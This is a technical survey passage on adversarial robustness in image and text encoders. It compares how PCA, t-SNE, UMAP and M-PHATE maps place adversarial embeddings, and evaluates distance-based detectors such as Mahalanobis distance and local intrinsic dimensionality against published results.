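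The text encoder also needs protection. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) applies FARE's objective to it, perturbing the text itself instead of its word embeddings. The paper's method, LEAF, changes one character. It tries a space at 50 random positions, keeps the position that moves the text's embedding furthest from the original, and then tries 50 random characters there. On a small CLIP model, this search took 3.2 seconds for 128 sentences, while a more thorough one took 118 seconds and gave almost the same robustness.

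Changing a single character can turn "cat" into "car", and training the encoder to give both the same embedding would erase a real difference in meaning. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues let the attack make such changes, natural accuracy on ImageNet fell from 74.7% to 65.5%, so they ruled out any change that creates a new English word.

With that rule and an already robust image encoder, LEAF raised accuracy on news topics under a one-character attack from 44.5% to 63.2%. Accuracy without an attack fell from 78.7% to 78.0% on the news texts and from 74.7% to 72.6% on ImageNet. When captions were used to search for images, the correct image came first 40.2% of the time after a two-character attack, up from 30.7%, while the rate for unaltered captions fell by 0.4 points. Nobody has yet tested these encoders against an attacker who alters the image and the text together.

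Like Engstrom and colleagues' image networks, the robust text encoders also produce embeddings that are easier to turn back into inputs. Abad Rocamora and colleagues searched for a text whose embedding matched that of a hidden caption. The search recovered 34.4% of the caption's words with the standard encoder and 46.4% with the robust one. The recovered words were mostly in the wrong order with both encoders.

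## What do two-dimensional maps of embeddings show about adversarial examples?

Two-dimensional maps can show roughly which cluster an adversarial example's embedding lies nearest, but distances on them are unreliable. An embedding often has hundreds of values, and dimensionality reduction replaces them with two or three coordinates, which loses some relations between points. For example, no more than three points on a flat page can all be equally far apart. In a ten-class network that has reached neural collapse, the class means are all equally far apart, so a flat map has to place some classes closer together than others.

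### PCA

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the simplest of the common methods. It subtracts the average embedding h̄ from every embedding and computes the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of values varies together. The eigenvectors of this matrix are directions at right angles to each other, and each eigenvalue is the variance of the data along its direction. PCA takes the two directions with the largest eigenvalues, u₁ and u₂, and places each embedding h at

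(u₁ · (h − h̄), u₂ · (h − h̄))

PCA keeps more of the variance than any other flat projection. It preserves the largest overall differences, but it can place points on top of each other if they differ only in directions the map leaves out. This is a serious problem for collapsed clusters. Ten equally spaced class means vary equally in nine directions, so a two-dimensional map keeps only about 22% of their variance.

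### t-SNE and UMAP

t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) tries to keep each point's neighbours close to it. For every pair of embeddings xᵢ and xⱼ, it computes an affinity:

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²), summed over all k ≠ i

The affinities from point i add up to 1. The width σᵢ differs from point to point and depends on a setting called perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours each point should have. The algorithm adjusts σᵢ until

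2^H = perplexity, where H = −Σ p(j|i) · log₂ p(j|i)

If a point had equal affinity to 30 others and none to the rest, H would be log₂ 30 and the perplexity would be 30. In a sparse region, σᵢ has to be large to reach the same perplexity, so the map evens out differences in density.

t-SNE then combines the two affinities of each pair into pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n, where n is the number of points. The positions zᵢ on the map have affinities of their own:

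qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + ‖zₖ − zₗ‖²)⁻¹, summed over all pairs k ≠ l

The algorithm moves the points to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ). Placing close neighbours far apart raises this sum much more than placing distant points too close together. The map therefore keeps neighbourhoods fairly well, but the sizes of clusters and the gaps between them mean little.

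UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) works similarly, but gives weights only to each point's k nearest neighbours:

p(j|i) = exp(−max(0, ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ − ρᵢ) / σᵢ)

Here ρᵢ is the distance from point i to its nearest neighbour, and the algorithm chooses σᵢ so that the k weights add up to log₂ k. The nearest neighbour gets a weight of 1, however far away it is. A point with neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 3 gets the same weights as one with neighbours at 101, 102 and 103, so a map may draw an isolated embedding at the edge of a cluster.

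UMAP combines the two weights of a pair as p(j|i) + p(i|j) − p(j|i) · p(i|j). Two weights of 0.5 give 0.75. Weights of 1 and 0 give 1, so a link stays strong even if only one of the points has the other among its neighbours. The algorithm then looks for map positions whose weights match the combined weights as closely as possible, measured by cross-entropy.

### PHATE and M-PHATE

PHATE tries to preserve the broad arrangement of the data as well as local neighbourhoods. Gigante, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing the PHATE of Neural Networks*, describe its steps:

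1. Compute an affinity between every pair of points, which falls as the distance between them grows.
2. Divide each row of the affinity matrix by its sum. Entry (i, j) of the resulting matrix P is the probability that a random walk at point i steps to point j.
3. Raise P to the power t, which gives the probabilities after t steps. The algorithm chooses t automatically.
4. Measure the distance between points i and j as ‖log Pᵗ(i) − log Pᵗ(j)‖₂, where Pᵗ(i) is row i of the matrix.
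5. Place the points in two or three dimensions so that distances on the map match these distances as closely as possible. This step is called multidimensional scaling.

The logarithm gives weight to relations between distant points. A fall in probability from 0.5 to 0.4 changes the logarithm by only 0.22, while a fall from 0.001 to 0.0001 changes it by 2.3. Two points therefore end up close together only if walks from both have about the same chance of reaching each distant region.

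Gigante and colleagues extended PHATE to follow a network through training. Their method, M-PHATE, originally tracked hidden units, which are the neurons between a network's input and output. It records how every unit responds to the same inputs after each epoch and rescales each unit's responses to mean 0 and variance 1. It then builds a graph with one point for every unit at every epoch. The graph links units that respond similarly in the same epoch, and links each unit to itself in other epochs. PHATE draws this graph as a map on which each unit traces a path through training. *Multiway Multislice PHATE* (2024) adapts the method to recurrent networks.

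In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) used M-PHATE to follow test images instead of units. Each point in the map is one image at one epoch, so 1,000 images over 50 epochs give 50,000 points. M-PHATE links images that have similar embeddings in the same epoch, and links each image to itself in other epochs.

M-PHATE is better at following one item through time than at showing which items are alike at a given moment. When Gigante and colleagues tested it on the hidden units of a small MNIST network, the map kept, on average, 95% of a unit's ten nearest neighbours among its own states at other epochs, but only 26% of its ten nearest neighbours among other units in the same epoch. That 26% was still the highest of all the methods they compared, and ordinary t-SNE kept 6%. Maps of images could be more or less accurate than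 these maps of units.

### Which method places adversarial examples best?

*Visualizing Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Inputs* (Steinberg and Munro, 2021) proposed a score called POP-2 for comparing maps. The score is the share of adversarial images whose nearest unaltered image on the map has the class that the network predicted for the adversarial image. Guessing would give about 10%.

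They trained a standard ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and attacked the 9,276 test images it had classified correctly. FGSM with a budget of 3/255 reduced accuracy on these images to 17.2%. BIM, a multi-step version of FGSM, reduced it to 0.5% with the same budget. C&W, which searches for a very small ℓ2 change, reduced it to zero. The table shows average scores over 100 runs.

| Method | FGSM | BIM | C&W |
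|---|---|---|---|
| UMAP | 86.2% | 99.5% | 34.7% |
| Parametric UMAP | 85.9% | 99.0% | 33.7% |
| t-SNE | 85.5% | 99.5% | 21.4% |
| PCA | 29.0% | 40.6% | 19.7% |
| Parametric UMAP, fitted to unaltered images only | 81.9% | 97.7% | 26.3% |
| PCA, fitted to unaltered images only | 28.9% | 37.7% | 20.6% |
| UMAP, fitted to unaltered images only | 15.9% | 13.8% | 12.0% |

UMAP did best against all three attacks, though its lead over t-SNE was tiny for FGSM and BIM. Steinberg and Munro used default settings throughout, so tuning could change the ranking. PCA scored low, as one would expect if the class means vary in many directions.

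For the last three rows, they made the map from unaltered images alone and then added the adversarial ones. Keeping the same background for every attack makes the attacks easier to compare. Ordinary UMAP scored little better than guessing on these maps. Parametric UMAP, which trains a small network to compute map positions, handled the new points much better.

Steinberg and Munro suggest that POP-2 may not suit C&W, but they don't explain the low scores for this attack. A likely reason is that C&W moves an embedding only just across the decision boundary, where the nearest unaltered image may still belong to the true class. If so, even a perfect map would get a low score. They don't report the same score for the original 512-value embeddings, which would show how much of the shortfall comes from the maps.

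Their maps are consistent with this explanation. Adversarial aeroplanes made with C&W gathered slightly outside the aeroplane cluster, partly in an area with few unaltered images. With FGSM, many adversarial cars filled the truck cluster, and adversarial birds spread over several clusters.

The unaltered images also formed a group of vehicles and a group of animals, connected by aeroplanes and birds. This was a standard network, so a division between animals and vehicles on a map isn't evidence of adversarial training.

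### Adversarial examples from layer to layer

In *Examining the Proximity of Adversarial Examples to Class Manifolds in Deep Networks*, Pócoš, Bečková and Farkaš (2022) mapped every hidden layer instead of only the penultimate one. They used three standard networks: a fully connected network and a convolutional network for MNIST, and a deeper convolutional network for CIFAR-10.

They attacked each network with PGD, C&W, EAD and a method that alters as few pixels as possible. EAD looks for a small ℓ1 change (the sum of the absolute changes). They also made "rubbish" images, which look like random noise but which the network assigns to a class with at least 95% confidence.

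On the UMAP maps, adversarial examples of all four kinds were mixed in with ordinary test images in most layers. They visibly separated only towards the last layers, and the PGD examples separated most. The rubbish images were separate from the test images in every layer, and towards the last layers they split into ten groups, one for each class.

Pócoš and colleagues checked the maps against the full activations with the soft nearest-neighbour loss:

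−(1/b) · Σᵢ log( Σ exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / T) / Σ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / T) )

Here b is the number of points, and the two groups are adversarial examples and test images. The numerator sums over the other points in the same group as xᵢ, and the denominator sums over all other points. T controls how far away a point can be and still count, and the algorithm adjusts it to minimize the loss. The loss is log 2, or about 0.69, if half of the total weight around each point comes from its own group, and close to zero if nearly all of it does.

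On MNIST, this score agreed with the maps. Adversarial examples were strongly mixed with test images, and the mixing decreased slightly towards the last layers, starting in earlier layers for PGD than for the other attacks. The rubbish images were almost completely separate. The calculation can be unstable in high dimensions, so Pócoš and colleagues did not use it on the CIFAR-10 network. The evidence for mixing in that network comes only from the UMAP maps.

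Adversarial examples can mix with test images even when they are far from their true class. If an attack moved every cat into the middle of the dog cluster, the adversarial cats would be mixed with ordinary dogs. A map has to show the true and predicted classes to distinguish this case from one where adversarial examples stay near their true class.

The pattern in a map also depends on which layer it shows, or whether it shows the images themselves. In *MAD-VAE*, Morlock and Wang (2020) applied UMAP to the pixels of attacked MNIST images. The images still formed clusters, but the clusters no longer matched the predicted classes, presumably because an attacked 3 still has mostly the pixels of a 3.

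### Why some adversarial examples stay near their true class

Pócoš and colleagues counted neighbours in the full activation space to see which class the adversarial examples were close to. They took images of one class that an attack had made the network misclassify as another, found each one's nearest training images from those two classes, and calculated the share that belonged to the true class.

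In the early layers, most neighbours belonged to the true class, but in later layers the result depended on the attack. With PGD, almost all neighbours came from the wrong class after several layers in the fully connected network and the CIFAR-10 network, but only at the end in the convolutional MNIST network. With C&W and EAD, most neighbours near the last hidden layer often still came from the true class, even though the network misclassified the input. With the attack on single pixels, a small majority came from the wrong class. PGD also had the largest effect under a second method, which measured distances to each class differently.

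Cluster leaping, in which attacked embeddings end up near another class mean, therefore seems to depend on the type of attack. Su and colleagues observed it with PGD, and Pócoš and colleagues got similar results with PGD. PGD keeps raising the loss until it runs out of steps, even after the prediction has changed. C&W and EAD search for the smallest change that works, so nothing in their objectives pushes the example far past the boundary. On CIFAR-10, PGD perturbations had an average ℓ2 length of 1.46, compared with 0.21 for C&W.

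An embedding can be on the wrong side of the boundary and still have mostly true-class neighbours. Suppose the embeddings of two classes lie along a line, with cats between 0 and 4.5, dogs between 9 and 11, and the boundary at 5. If an attack moves a cat's embedding to 5.2, the network classifies it as a dog, but the nearest cat is 0.7 away and the nearest dog is 3.8 away.

Su and colleagues also trained their networks until the clusters collapsed, which Pócoš and colleagues don't report doing. Looser clusters could make it easier for an adversarial example to keep its old neighbours, but they can't explain why PGD and C&W gave different results on the same network. One could test whether the margin by which the wrong class outscores the others explains that difference by running C&W with increasing required margins. If it does, the neighbours should gradually switch to the wrong class.

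### Forty-eight small networks

Pócoš and colleagues studied only standard networks. Ismalej and colleagues compared standard and adversarially trained ones, using small fully connected networks with a penultimate layer of 64 values. They trained each network on 1,000 MNIST images and measured its response to 1,000 test images. Of the 48 networks, three were standard and 45 were adversarially trained, one for each combination of three attacks, five budgets and three random starts.

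All three attacks take a single step along the gradient g of the loss and differ in how they scale g. The table shows their effect at the middle budget, where ε is 0.5 for the ℓ2 attack and 8/255 for the other two.

| Attack | Perturbation | Average ℓ2 length | Accuracy lost by the standard network |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | ε · sign(g) | 0.67 | 23.2 points |
| ℓ2 | ε · g / ‖g‖₂ | 0.38 | 16.8 points |
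| Peak-scaled | ε · g / ‖g‖∞ | 0.16 | 5.5 points |

Ismalej and colleagues call the last attack ℓ∞, but FGSM has the same ℓ∞ limit, so "peak-scaled" is a less confusing name. The peak-scaled attack changes the pixel with the largest gradient by the full ε and the others in proportion to their gradients. For a gradient of (1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1) and an ε of 0.03, FGSM changes every value by 0.03, while the peak-scaled attack changes the first by 0.03 and the others by 0.003.

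They used three measures of how far an attack moves the embeddings:

- **Displacement** is the average distance between an image's clean and perturbed embeddings, divided by the median distance between two clean embeddings.
- **Distributional distance** compares the whole set of clean embeddings with the whole set of perturbed ones. They used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), whose square is the average similarity within the clean set, plus the average within the perturbed set, minus twice the average between the sets. Similarity falls from 1 towards 0 as two embeddings move apart.
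- **Neighbour recovery** is the share of perturbed embeddings that have their own clean version among their ten nearest clean embeddings.

These measures can disagree. If an attack moved every class exactly onto the next one, as Su and colleagues' targeted attacks nearly did, the two sets of embeddings would look the same as a whole, so the MMD would be close to zero even though every image had moved a long way and neighbour recovery had fallen sharply.

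### Do accuracy and geometry disagree?

The main measurements come from three-dimensional M-PHATE maps of clean and perturbed embeddings together. For every combination of defence, attack and budget, the average displacement was no larger in the adversarially trained networks than in the standard ones. This would be expected if adversarial training reduces how far a small change in the input can move an embedding.

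More surprisingly, Ismalej and colleagues report that the three defences ranked in opposite orders on accuracy and geometry. The networks trained with the peak-scaled attack lost the least accuracy when each network was tested against the attack it had trained on. But they did worst on the geometric measures, which were averaged over all three attacks. At the three largest budgets, they had the highest displacement of the three defences (0.095, 0.153 and 0.233) and the lowest neighbour recovery (77%, 55% and 30%).

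The contradiction disappears when every network faces the same attack. The next table shows the accuracy lost at the second-largest budget, in percentage points.

| Training | FGSM attack | ℓ2 attack | Peak-scaled attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 59.7 | 46.4 | 12.7 |
| FGSM | 18.6 | 23.9 | 4.1 |
| ℓ2 | 23.1 | 22.0 | 5.0 |
| Peak-scaled | 37.8 | 32.0 | 8.9 |

When all three defences face the same attack, peak-scaled training is the worst in every column, at the smallest, middle and largest budgets. It looks best when each defence is tested on its own attack, losing 8.9 points at the smallest budget while the others lose 18.6 and 22.0, but only because its attack is so weak that even the standard network loses just 12.7 points to it. Ismalej and colleagues acknowledge that the attacks differ in difficulty and that accuracy under shared attacks agrees with the geometric ranking. Their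 result is a good argument against scoring each defence on its own attack, but it isn't evidence of a problem that can be detected only from geometry.

The ℓ2 and peak-scaled attacks also move an image in the same direction, since both perturbations are multiples of g. They differ only in length, with the peak-scaled perturbation on average about 43% as long. Peak-scaled training is therefore close to ℓ2 training with a smaller budget, and one would expect it to give less robustness. It was also much easier in an earlier run, presented in Ismalej's (2025) talk *Adversarial Robustness and the Evolution of Latent Geometries in Neural Networks*. At the largest budget, training accuracy was 99.6% with the peak-scaled attack, compared with 67.8% with ℓ2 and 65.2% with FGSM.

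A fairer design would match the attacks by the actual length of their perturbations, as Ismalej and colleagues suggest for future work. Their figures allow one rough comparison of this kind. The peak-scaled attack at the largest budget and FGSM at the middle budget have similar ℓ2 lengths, 0.64 and 0.67. The standard network lost 38.0 points to the first and 23.2 to the second, so the peak-scaled attack is stronger at similar ℓ2 length.

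Geometry and accuracy also improved by different amounts. Under FGSM attacks at the largest budget, peak-scaled training reduced displacement from 0.414 to 0.300, more than half the improvement from FGSM training. But it reduced the loss of accuracy from 85.6 to 72.1 points, only about a quarter of the improvement from FGSM training. The two can differ because a smaller displacement helps accuracy only if the embedding stays on the correct side of the decision boundary.

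### The map against the raw embeddings

An appendix repeats the measurements on the original 64-value embeddings, and some results are very different. Under FGSM at the second-largest budget, the standard network's neighbour recovery was 87.4% in the original space but 24.7% on the map. Anyone looking only at the map would conclude that the attack had moved most embeddings far from where they started.

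The network classified only 29.6% of these attacked images correctly. So more than half of all the images must have been misclassified even though their clean versions were still among their ten nearest neighbors in the embedding space. This is further evidence that an image can be misclassified without cluster leaping, although these networks were small and the attack took only one step.

The map also changed the ranking of the defences. The next table shows the squared MMD at the largest budget, where a lower value means the attack shifted the embeddings less as a whole.

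| Training | ℓ2 attack, original space | ℓ2 attack, map | Peak-scaled attack, original space | Peak-scaled attack, map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0152 | 0.0206 | 0.0031 | 0.0090 |
| FGSM | 0.0089 | 0.0076 | 0.0009 | 0.0014 |
| ℓ2 | 0.0072 | 0.0076 | 0.0015 | 0.0024 |
| Peak-scaled | 0.0065 | 0.0140 | 0.0014 | 0.0036 |

Under the ℓ2 attack, peak-scaled training is the best defence in the original space and the worst on the map. Under the peak-scaled attack, it is second in the original space, roughly level with ℓ2 training, and again last on the map. Under FGSM, it is last in the original space, at 0.0171 compared with 0.0146 for ℓ2 training and 0.0091 for FGSM training. The claim that this defence consistently ranks last geometrically therefore depends partly on the map. The finding that adversarial training doesn't increase the shift is better supported, because the squared MMD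 supports it in the original space too.

The way M-PHATE joins clean and perturbed images may cause some of the distortion. The link between an image's two versions has the weight exp(−(dᵢ/σ)²), where dᵢ is the distance between their embeddings and σ is the average of these distances. A pair at the average distance therefore gets a weight of about 0.37, however large that average is. If an attack moved every embedding by the same vector, the distances among the perturbed embeddings would match those among the clean ones, and every link between the two sets would have a weight of about 0.37. The graph Ismalej and colleagues describe, and therefore the map, would be the same for a vector of length 0.1 as for one of length 100. Real attacks move embeddings in different directions, and displacement on the maps did grow with the attack budget, so it gives some information about distance but can't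 measure it accurately.

The maps of training over 50 epochs are harder to check. Points from the first hidden layer followed fairly orderly paths, while those from the second were difficult to trace, especially in networks trained with large budgets. Ismalej and colleagues judged these paths by eye, and the disorder could come from the networks or from reducing 50,000 points to two dimensions. Measuring how far each image's embedding moves between epochs, before the reduction, would help to distinguish these causes.

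## Can a map or a distance measure pick out atypical adversarial examples?

A distance measure can pick out atypical adversarial examples if a researcher computes it in the full embedding space and compares the results with those for ordinary images. A two-dimensional map can't do this reliably because t-SNE and UMAP tend to draw distant points close to a cluster, which may hide the atypical examples.

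### Where an attacked embedding can end up

Suppose an attack makes a network classify a photograph of a cat as a dog. The photograph's embedding may now lie inside the dog cluster, between the cat and dog clusters, or, if the adversarial example is atypical, far from every cluster.

When cluster leaping moves an image's embedding inside the dog cluster, the embedding looks like any other dog's on a map, and its distance from the dog mean is normal. Joe, Hamm and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Separate Clusters of Adversarial Representations for Robust Adversarial Detection*, trained an MNIST network to gather each digit's embeddings around a fixed centre. On a t-SNE map, the attacked digits likewise formed groups that overlapped the clean clusters of their target classes. Some overlap is unsurprising because the attack steered embeddings towards those centres, but the researchers report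 similar overlaps in an ordinary classifier and in three existing detectors.

C&W attacks are more likely to leave embeddings between clusters. These can look unusual on a map, as can embeddings far from every cluster.

The network's confidence isn't enough to tell which case applies. Because the last layer is linear, the gap between the dog and cat scores grows in proportion to the embedding's distance from the boundary. An embedding just past the boundary gets nearly equal probabilities for the two classes, but one far outside every cluster can get a probability close to 1 for "dog", like one in the middle of the dog cluster.

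### Why a map can hide a distant embedding

In t-SNE, each point's affinities to the other points add up to 1, however far away those points are. For example, if an embedding has only four others around it, at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the width σ is 2, its affinities are 0.45, 0.31, 0.17 and 0.07. If all four distances become ten times larger, the algorithm makes σ ten times larger to keep the same perplexity, and the affinities stay the same.

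The same happens if an attack pushes the embedding in a direction that clean embeddings don't use. Suppose it moves the embedding 10 units at right angles to the plane of the other four. By Pythagoras, every squared distance grows by 100, so the distances become 10.05, 10.20, 10.44 and 10.77. The extra 100 multiplies every term in the affinity formula by the same factor, which cancels out, so the embedding keeps its old affinities even with the same σ.

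The affinities in the other direction fall, because the four neighbours now have other points closer to them. But t-SNE averages the two directions, so even the most remote embedding keeps at least half the total affinity of an average point. A map position far from everything would not match that affinity, so the algorithm moves the point closer to the others.

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved this in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*. They measure how extreme an outlier is by the gap between it and the other points, divided by the largest distance between any two of the others (or by 1 if that distance is less than 1). This ratio is at most about 3.27 on any finished t-SNE map with many points, whatever the data. An embedding a thousand cluster-widths away could therefore appear at most about three widths away on the map. In their experiments the ratio was rarely above 0.2, and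 some outliers landed in the middle of the other points.

For example, they mapped 5,050 records of financial activity, 50 of them fraudulent. Most of the fraudulent records stood apart on a PCA map, but t-SNE mixed them in with the rest. UMAP also hid outliers, tending to place them deep inside clusters, whereas t-SNE more often put them at the edge. This fits UMAP's rule of giving full weight to each point's nearest neighbour.

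PCA can also hide an outlier that lies in a direction the map leaves out. Suppose 1,000 embeddings form ten equal, fully collapsed clusters, with every class mean 10 units from the centre and a variance of about 11 in each of the nine directions that the means span. A single embedding 30 units out in a tenth direction adds a variance of only about 0.9, so a two-dimensional PCA map leaves that direction out and places the outlier near the centre. The outlier would have to be about 105 units from the centre for the map to include its direction.

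### False outliers, and what maps are good for

A map can also show separation where there is almost none. When all the points are nearly the same distance apart, as often happens in high dimensions, tiny differences can determine the whole t-SNE map. Bergam and colleagues took 200 points that were all the same distance from each other, changed the squared distances by about 1%, and got completely different maps depending on how they changed them. A separate cluster of adversarial examples may therefore reflect a very small difference in the embeddings.

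Adding adversarial examples can also change how the *clean* embeddings appear. In a test with 2,225 news articles, Bergam and colleagues added 220 points between clusters, which halved a standard score for how well the t-SNE map separated the articles' topics. Adding 1,100 distant outliers did not damage the clusters. An attack that leaves embeddings between clusters could therefore make clusters across the whole map harder to tell apart, while one that sends them far away might not be visible on the map.

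Maps are still useful for seeing groups. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, prove that t-SNE recovers clusters that are well separated in the original space. A map can therefore show whether most attacked cat images lie in the dog cluster, and it can suggest individual images to examine. But clusters that look distinct on a map may not be well separated in the data.

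### Distance to the class means

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an embedding lies from a class mean, relative to how much clean embeddings usually vary in that direction:

D_c(h) = √( (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c) )

Here h is the embedding, μ_c is the mean of class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix of clean embeddings around their own class means. The detector computes this distance for every class and keeps the smallest.

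Suppose embeddings have two coordinates, with the cat mean at (0, 0) and the dog mean at (10, 0). In both classes, the standard deviation is 1 along the first coordinate and 0.1 along the second, and the two coordinates are uncorrelated. The table shows three places where the embedding of an attacked cat image might end up.

| Position | Embedding | Euclidean distance to nearest mean | Mahalanobis distance to nearest mean |
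|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the dog cluster | (9.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Between the clusters | (5.2, 0) | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Far from both | (9.5, 2) | 2.1 | 20.0 |

The embedding at (9.5, 2) is closer to a class in Euclidean distance than the one between the clusters. But its Mahalanobis distance is much larger, because clean embeddings almost never vary by 2 along the second coordinate. The result also rules out a position between the two classes. Their means are 10 apart in Mahalanobis distance too, so every point on the line between them is within 5 of the nearer mean.

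*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) introduced this detector. *Out-of-Distribution Example Detection in Deep Neural Networks using Distance to Modelled Embedding* (2021) describes the original version as repeating the calculation for every layer and achieving the best results reported at the time on adversarial examples and on inputs unlike the training data.

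*Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026), which uses the detector as a baseline, explains that perturbations typically push samples away from the natural data manifold. But the detector measures embeddings, so it misses an image that is off the manifold if the image's embedding is in the middle of the dog cluster.

Neural collapse also makes it harder to set a threshold on Mahalanobis distance. If training embeddings have shrunk to a standard deviation of 0.1 but embeddings of new images still have a standard deviation of 1, an ordinary new image will typically lie about 10 training standard deviations from the mean in each direction. A threshold based on the training images would then reject most new clean images.

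### Distance to neighbours and local dimension

Nearest-neighbour distance is the average distance from an embedding to its k nearest clean embeddings, and it doesn't require clusters to have a particular shape. In the earlier example with four neighbours, the attack raises this average from 2.5 to about 10.4, so it shows the movement that t-SNE's affinities did not.

The choice of distance matters. A version based on the cosine of the angle between embeddings ignores their length, so it can't distinguish an embedding from one ten times further out in the same direction. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) tested images altered by at least a set amount for which the network nevertheless kept its original answer. The Mahalanobis detector flagged all of them, and a cosine nearest-neighbour detector flagged none. (These images are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, since the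 network's answer doesn't change.)

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. On a line, doubling the radius doubles the number of neighbours, and on a plane it quadruples it. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, estimate it from the distances r₁ to r_k to the k nearest clean embeddings:

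LID = −( (1/k) · Σ log(rᵢ / r_k) )⁻¹

The LID estimate is about 1.7 for neighbour distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4. After the attack, the same embedding has neighbour distances of 10.05 to 10.77, and the estimate is about 26. It rises because all the neighbours are now at nearly the same distance. If every distance had become ten times larger, their ratios and the LID would not have changed.

LID can also detect differences that density misses. Ma and colleagues give an example of a normal point and an adversarial one that have the same number of neighbours within a fixed distance and the same average distance to them, but whose estimated LIDs are 1.53 and 4.36, respectively.

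### Early detection results

Ma and colleagues estimated the LID in every layer of a network by comparing images with batches of 100 clean images. They then trained a simple linear classifier (logistic regression) to separate adversarial images from clean and noisy ones. The noise was the same size as the adversarial perturbations, so the classifier couldn't succeed just by detecting that an image had changed.

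They measured success by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial image scores higher than a randomly chosen image of the other kind. Guessing gives 50%. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10, along with those for kernel density, which estimates how many clean embeddings lie nearby.

| Attack | Kernel density | LID |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 64.92% | 82.38% |
| BIM, stopping once it succeeds | 68.38% | 82.51% |
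| BIM, always 50 steps | 98.70% | 99.78% |
| JSMA (changes a few pixels) | 85.77% | 95.87% |
| C&W | 91.35% | 98.94% |

LID did better in every case, but a high score here doesn't show that the embeddings were far from all clusters. The logistic regression learned from adversarial examples, so it could also have learned to flag images that looked *too* typical. Something like this happened with another detector in the same experiments, which measured how much predictions varied when random parts of the network were switched off. After training on single-step attacks, this detector had an AUC of 2.65% on the 50-step BIM images, which means it nearly always rated them as more normal than the images that no attacker had altered.

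Detection also depends on the layer. In the CIFAR-10 network, LID began to separate adversarial images only in the fully connected layers near the end, and worked best on the final class probabilities. Good detection from those probabilities is weak evidence about distances in the penultimate layer.

Ma and colleagues also removed every clean image that the network misclassified, so they never tested whether their detector could distinguish adversarial examples from ordinary mistakes, which might also lie between clusters. In *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) found that LID was ineffective at detecting adversarial examples made using a different network.

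### Newer comparisons

*GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared four measures on models that combine images and text. The next table shows AUCs for ImageNet pictures attacked with perturbations of at most 8/255. Unlike CLIP, ALBEF has extra layers that fuse the image and text embeddings.

| Measure | CLIP, attack on image embedding | ALBEF, attack on image embedding | ALBEF, attack on fused embedding |
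|---|---|---|---|
| LID | 99.31% | 91.85% | 78.77% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 99.65% | 98.60% | 51.92% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 96.62% | 99.94% | 81.41% |
| Kernel density | 98.72% | 96.78% | 66.83% |

No measure is best in every case. Detection was nearly perfect when the attack targeted the image embedding, but much worse when it targeted the fused one. All the measures except LID used only the image embedding, which an attack on the fused embedding need not move far. The results for CLIP may also not carry over to attacks that aim for a particular wrong class, because those are more likely to end inside a cluster.

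Hasanebrahimi and colleagues offer a proof that adversarial embeddings are, on average, further than clean ones from a randomly chosen clean embedding. The proof assumes that adversarial embeddings lie well off the surface that clean embeddings form, but even then the conclusion can't hold for every arrangement. If ten collapsed clusters are equally spaced, with their means at distance r from the centre, an embedding at the exact centre is far from every cluster, and its average distance to a random clean embedding is r. The average is larger for an ordinary embedding at a class mean, at 1.34r, because nine of the ten clusters are 1.49r away.

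Average distance would therefore miss the embedding at the centre, but nearest-neighbour distance would detect it. Their version of the Mahalanobis distance would miss it too. That version uses one mean for all the data instead of one per class, so the embedding at the centre would have a distance of zero.

Other recent results are less favourable to the Mahalanobis distance. On radiology images, *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) found it less accurate than a noise-based method on all the models tested, with more false alarms. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) tested it on images altered to fool deepfake detectors. With one combination of image encoders, its AUC was 51.5% for separating these attacked images from all others. The AUC fell to 2.2% for separating them from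 harmless images that had been through strong JPEG compression, because the compressed images nearly always had larger distances.

The same investigation shows that a promising map can mislead. In a pilot with 100 images of each kind, a t-SNE map showed four distinct clusters, with the adversarial and compressed images apart from each other. But the researchers gave up on finding outliers among the embeddings after refitting a multi-layer Mahalanobis detector on the full data.

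### A separate cluster for adversarial examples

Joe and colleagues tried to train a network to move adversarial examples out of the wrong clusters. They gave each class a fixed centre and added another centre, at the origin, for adversarial examples. During training, they attacked the current network and checked where each attacked image's embedding landed. If it fell inside another class's cluster, they assigned the image to the adversarial centre; otherwise, they kept its original label. They then trained the network to bring every embedding closer to its assigned centre.

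The finished network assigns an image to the class with the nearest centre, but rejects it if the distance exceeds a threshold. Joe and colleagues set the thresholds so that the network rejects 1% of clean images.

Detection scores fall when the attacker knows the detector, so the main tests assume that the attacker knows it. The table shows how often untargeted PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 both fooled the network and escaped detection. The last column gives the worst result across all perturbation types tested. For Mądry's method and TRADES, a low class probability counted as the sign of an attack.

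| Method | Natural accuracy | ℓ∞ budget 0.03 | ℓ∞ budget 0.06 | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate adversarial cluster | 84% | 40% | 61% | 72% |
| Same method without that cluster | 87% | 55% | 89% | 94% |
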